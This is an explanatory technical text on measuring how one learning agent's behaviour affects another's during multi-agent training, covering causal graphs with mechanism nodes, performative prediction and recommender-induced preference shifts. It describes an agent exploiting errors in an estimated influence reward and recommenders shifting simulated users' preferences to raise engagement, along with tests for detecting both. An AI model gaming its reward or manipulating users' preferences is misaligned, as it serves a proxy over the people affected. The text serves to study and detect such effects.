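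The *frozen effect* is J's immediate response to a change in K's move, with both policies and J's memory held fixed. Forcing K to go left instead of right raises J's chance of going left by 0.6.

The *adapting effect* also includes what J's memory carries into later steps. Suppose each episode has two rounds, and J stops following K once it has seen K miss the apple. We force K to miss in the first round. If K goes right in the second, J goes left with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2, because it ignores K and prefers the side where the apple usually is. J's network weights haven't changed, and if we restored J's old memory between the rounds, K's first move would have no effect on J's second.

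The *retrained effect* is the effect of changing K's policy, measured after J has retrained. Suppose K starts choosing its path by tossing a coin. At first J keeps following K and reaches the apple only half the time. After retraining, J ignores K, prefers left, and reaches the apple with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The change in K's policy therefore lowers J's probability of reaching the apple by 0.30 while J's policy is frozen, but by only 0.06 after J has retrained.

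| Effect | What can change in response | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | J's next action | Run J's saved network on each of K's moves, with the same memory |
| Adapting | J's memory and later actions | Restore a saved moment, change K's move and run the episode to the end |
| Retrained | J's network | Change K's policy, train J again and measure its new behaviour |

The third experiment also needs a control run, in which J trains for as long while K's policy stays the same. Suppose J stops exploring during the extra training. It then reaches the apple 90% of the time with the coin-tossing K and every time with the old K, so the retrained effect is −0.1. J reached the apple 80% of the time before the extra training, so comparing before and after would give +0.1, which has the wrong sign.

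### Adding policies to the causal graph

An ordinary causal graph of the fork can't represent the retrained effect, because it treats J's policy as a fixed rule. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) adds a mechanism node for each variable to represent the rule that determines the variable's value. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means that changing the first rule changes the second. This drops the usual assumption that we can replace one function in a causal model without changing the others.

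In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If we put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, going right succeeds with probability 0.30. A mouse that has learned about the change goes left instead and succeeds with probability 0.70 again. The graph therefore has two arrows into the mouse's decision rule, one from the rule that places the cheese and one from the slipperiness of the ice.

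The two levels of the graph need different experiments. To intervene on a mechanism, we change it in every episode, let the mouse learn, and measure its decision rule once learning has settled. To intervene on an ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, we wait until learning has settled and then change the variable in a single episode. Frozen and adapting effects are both effects of single-episode interventions.

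To test for an arrow from one node to another, Kenton and colleagues hold all other nodes fixed, vary the first, and check whether the second responds. They then test which outcomes the mouse pursues for their own sake. If we make finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, so position matters to it only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph if, among other conditions, agents always choose optimal policies. Trained networks' policies often aren't optimal, so if J doesn't respond to a change in K's policy, J may not have trained for long enough.

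Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, the reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that a system's classification as an agent can depend on whether the researcher includes mechanism nodes, even when two graphs describe essentially the same system. This objection is stronger against the definition than against using mechanism nodes to represent retraining.

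Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, distinguish changes that agents know about when they choose their policies (*pre-policy*) from changes made afterwards (*post-policy*). In their example, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees this decision but not the worker's temperament, then decides whether to hire. Suppose the worker never goes to university and the firm would reject any graduate. If we send the worker to university without telling the firm, the worker's expected payoff is −1.5.

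Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university with the firm's knowledge. A degree is then no evidence of temperament, so the firm hires everybody and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. We can calculate from the same payoffs that if the lottery were secret, half the workers would get −1.5 and the rest 5, an average of 1.75. The difference between 1.75 and 4.25 comes entirely from the firm's opportunity to change its policy.

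*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cases where each agent knows about only some of the changes. This would suit a team in which some policies retrain and others stay frozen.

The retrained effect may not be a single number. The job-market game has several equilibria, meaning combinations of policies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium, so Hammond and colleagues give a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. Training runs with different random seeds can also settle into different equilibria.

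### How a measure drifts

Some measures of influence change during training even if nobody's response does. Suppose J goes on following K with probability 0.8 while K becomes more predictable:

| K's probability of going left | Effect of left against right | Mutual information, K's own policy | Mutual information, equal probabilities | Standard error of the effect from 1,000 logged rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
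| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.193 nats | 0.193 nats | 0.025 |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.073 nats | 0.193 nats | 0.042 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.008 nats | 0.193 nats | 0.127 |

As K's probability of going left rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the mutual information under K's own policy falls by almost 90%, but the effect on J of K going left rather than right stays at 0.6. Someone who plotted only the mutual information might wrongly conclude that J had stopped paying attention to K. The effect does become harder to estimate from logs, because K goes right in only about 10 of the 1,000 rounds.

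The reverse can also happen. When K starts tossing a coin, it makes each move equally often, which is ideal for measuring its influence. But once J has retrained, J goes left with probability 0.8 whatever K does. The effect of K's move is now zero, so an estimate of 0.6 from before the retraining is wrong, however precise it was.

If both policies change, the measure can even move in the opposite direction to J's response. Suppose K's probability of going left rises to 0.99 while J learns to copy K perfectly. The effect of left against right rises from 0.6 to 1, but the mutual information under K's own policy falls from 0.073 to 0.056 nats. To separate the two changes, we can save both policies before and after, then test every combination:

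| | Old J (follows with probability 0.8) | New J (always follows) |
|---|---|---|
| Old K (left with probability 0.90) | 0.073 nats | 0.325 nats |
| New K (left with probability 0.99) | 0.008 nats | 0.056 nats |

J's new policy raises the figure in both rows, and K's new policy lowers it in both columns. But the two policies in each mixed pair never trained together, so in a richer environment they might put each other in unfamiliar situations.

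### Old data and outdated models

Training algorithms often store and reuse past episodes, which mixes data from many versions of each policy. Suppose J ignores K throughout training, and each agent goes left 10% of the time early on and 90% of the time later. If we pool equal numbers of early and late rounds, J goes left in 82% of the rounds where K went left and 18% of those where K went right. These figures match those for the two carts that followed a hidden light, except that the common cause is now the stage of training. If we record which version of each policy produced each round, we can compare rounds from the same stage and find the correct effect of zero.

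A learned model of another agent has a similar problem. Suppose J's response to K falls steadily from 0.6 to zero over 10,000 rounds. A model fitted to the latest 2,000 rounds describes J as it was about 1,000 rounds ago and overstates the response by about 0.06. Fitting it to the latest 200 rounds reduces this error to 0.006. But K goes right in only about 20 of those rounds, so the sampling error is now about 0.1.

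We can check whether the model is out of date by testing it on each new batch of rounds before training it on them. If its errors increase, J has probably changed. We should measure the errors separately for rounds where K goes left and rounds where K goes right. K goes left 90% of the time, so the overall error rate could be low even if the model is badly wrong about J's response to right.

### When the estimate is the reward

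Errors matter more if K's reward depends on the estimate, because training favours actions whose estimated influence is too high. Suppose K has 20 actions, none of which affects J, and the estimates of their influence have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.19, and K will learn to choose that action.

If the estimator keeps learning, new data about the chosen action will correct the mistake, and K will move on to the next action whose influence is overestimated. Underestimates can last longer because K rarely tries actions with low estimated influence, so it collects little data that could correct those estimates.

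K can also raise its influence reward without exploiting any error. The social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues is, on average, the mutual information under K's own policy. If K goes left half the time instead of 90% of the time, its average influence reward rises from 0.073 to 0.193 nats, even if J's response stays the same. The environment's reward may discourage such randomness, but the balance between the two rewards can change during training. Jaques and colleagues increased the weight on influence gradually, over 20 to 350 million steps depending on the setting.

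The SCIC reward of Du and colleagues closes this loophole because it draws K's actions with equal probability, whatever K's policy is. But the agents learn their policies at the same time as the reward, and the reward depends on predictions about actions that K may rarely take.

To test whether the reward still tracks real influence, we can freeze the policies, force K's actions in the environment, and compare J's actual responses with the estimate used for training. If the estimate keeps rising but the measured effect doesn't, K is probably exploiting errors in the estimate.

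### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, which in causal terms is the distribution under do(parameters = θ).

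They illustrate the idea with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1, and the model predicts that heads has probability 1/2 + θX. The real probability depends partly on the prediction:

P(heads) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the feature's own effect and ε is the strength of the feedback. Let both be 0.2. If we fit a model to data collected before any predictions were in use, we get θ = 0.2. Using that model changes the coin, so retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model predicts heads with probability 0.75 when X is 1, which is correct, and retraining no longer changes θ. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

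The model with the lowest error has θ = μ / (1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, and differs from the stable model. When X is 1, it predicts heads with probability 0.83, although the real probability is 0.77. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because it pushes the coin further from even odds and makes the outcome easier to predict.

A stable model can still influence outcomes. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the effect of deploying a model from the effect of retraining it, and points out that Perdomo and colleagues don't consider the case where no model is deployed. Suppose the coin has no feedback without a model. Deploying the stable model then raises the probability of heads from 0.70 to 0.75 when X is 1, while retraining it has no effect. Comparing only successive versions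 of the model would therefore miss the effect of deploying it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no flat regions) and small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Neural networks don't generally have convex losses, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the theory to make the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

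The theory describes how data change in response to a model without modelling what the people who produce the data want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) identifies this as the main difference from approaches that start with people's goals, as Hammond and colleagues do with the worker and the firm. The theory also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. This may be reasonable for a large population with stable habits, but J's response to K can depend on which of K's earlier policies J trained with.

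### Recommender systems that change their users

A recommender system can also make its users easier to predict. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies this with simulated users whose preferences change in response to what the system shows them. Users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a system can earn more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences.

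To measure how much a recommender shifts users' preferences, we need to know how those preferences would have changed without it. As a baseline, Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that shows random items, and they call the preference changes under it natural preference shifts. They score the items users chose under each system against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have had with random recommendations.

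| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, maximising immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, maximising long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning, maximising the sum | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The second system gets the most engagement, but its items would have had slightly negative value under users' initial or natural preferences. The third avoids most of this but loses some engagement. It was trained on the sum, so it was bound to have an advantage on that measure. The sum is also only one way to judge a shift, since people can change their preferences for good reasons.

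Researchers cannot observe users' preferences directly outside a simulation, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on 7,500 recorded sequences of ten interactions each. They assumed that they knew how preferences translate into choices. The model's estimate of the second system's sum was too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but its estimate for the third system was still higher.

They also trained recommenders inside this user model, so these policies optimised the model's estimates. The recommender trained this way to maximise engagement had an estimated engagement of 6.49, compared with 5.58 for the one trained on the simulated users. However, the model-trained recommender's true engagement was lower, at 6.40 compared with 7.49. The systems that maximised the sum showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

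All these users were simulated, and the researchers designed the environment so that a system would benefit from shifting preferences. The experiment shows that the measurement can work, but it doesn't show how much real recommender systems change people.

### Influence when the decision-maker can act again

The value of an action also depends on what the decision-maker can do next. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future*, argue that an average effect estimated from past data can be misleading here, because it assumes that everything after the action takes its usual course. They define the *influence power* of a variable X as:

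influence power = max over x of P\*(success | set X = x) − average over x of P\*(success | X = x occurs naturally)

P\* is the probability of success if the decision-maker makes the best choices from then on, which can include leaving things alone. Three of their examples show how far this can differ from the average effect:

- X affects Z, and Z affects the outcome. Each copies the one before it 90% of the time, so X has an average effect of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. But the decision-maker can set Z directly and succeed with probability 0.9 whatever X is. The influence power of X is therefore zero.
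- Success requires X and Z both to be 1, and even then occurs only half the time. Z is always 0 when X is 1 unless somebody changes it, so X has no average effect. If the decision-maker sets both, success has probability 0.5. If X is left to chance, it is 1 only half the time, and the probability is 0.25. The influence power is 0.25.
- X is a clue to a hidden condition that determines whether a later treatment will work. Setting X has an average effect of 0.08, but it destroys the clue. The best achievable probability of success falls from 0.65 to 0.50, so the influence power is −0.15.

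The third case resembles forcing K's move at the fork. J would lose its only evidence about where the apple is.

In a simulated medical task, choosing actions by influence power succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 51% for choosing them by average effect. In a farming task where a single variable was critical, the two methods did about equally well.

Influence power accounts for changes in the world caused by the decision-maker's own later choices, but not for other agents retraining in response. It also assumes those later choices are the best available, so it can overstate what an imperfect policy would achieve. To estimate it from logs, Tao and colleagues assume overlap and no hidden confounders. The logs must include a condition like the one in the third example, even if the decision-maker can't observe it when choosing.

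### A procedure for measuring during training

1. Save every policy at the same moments in training, and measure on the frozen copies, so that nothing learns during the measurement. If the policies have memory, decide whether to hold it fixed or let it update, and report which.
2. Use the same intervention distribution at every checkpoint, such as each of K's moves with equal probability. Start from the same set of saved situations too, because the situations that agents reach also change as they learn. It helps to add a second set from recent episodes, since the original situations may become unusual.
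3. Repeat the measurement at regular intervals. If two successive estimates differ by more than their sampling error, measure some checkpoints in between. When both policies have changed, test the old and new versions in every combination.
4. Train the whole group again from several random seeds, and report each result as well as the average. If the effect of K's move is 0.6 in three runs and zero in two, the average of 0.36 describes none of them. Running more episodes from one training run makes that run's estimate more precise, but it can't reveal this kind of variation.
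5. To measure a retrained effect, train with and without the change to K's policy, from the same checkpoints and for the same length of time. Continue until J's behaviour settles, or state how long J trained.
6. State the period to which the number applies. For example, a report might say that between rounds 40,000 and 60,000, forcing K left instead of right raised a frozen J's chance of going left by 0.55 to 0.62 in four of five training runs. If training continues, applying that figure to round 80,000 is a forecast, and a new checkpoint can test it.
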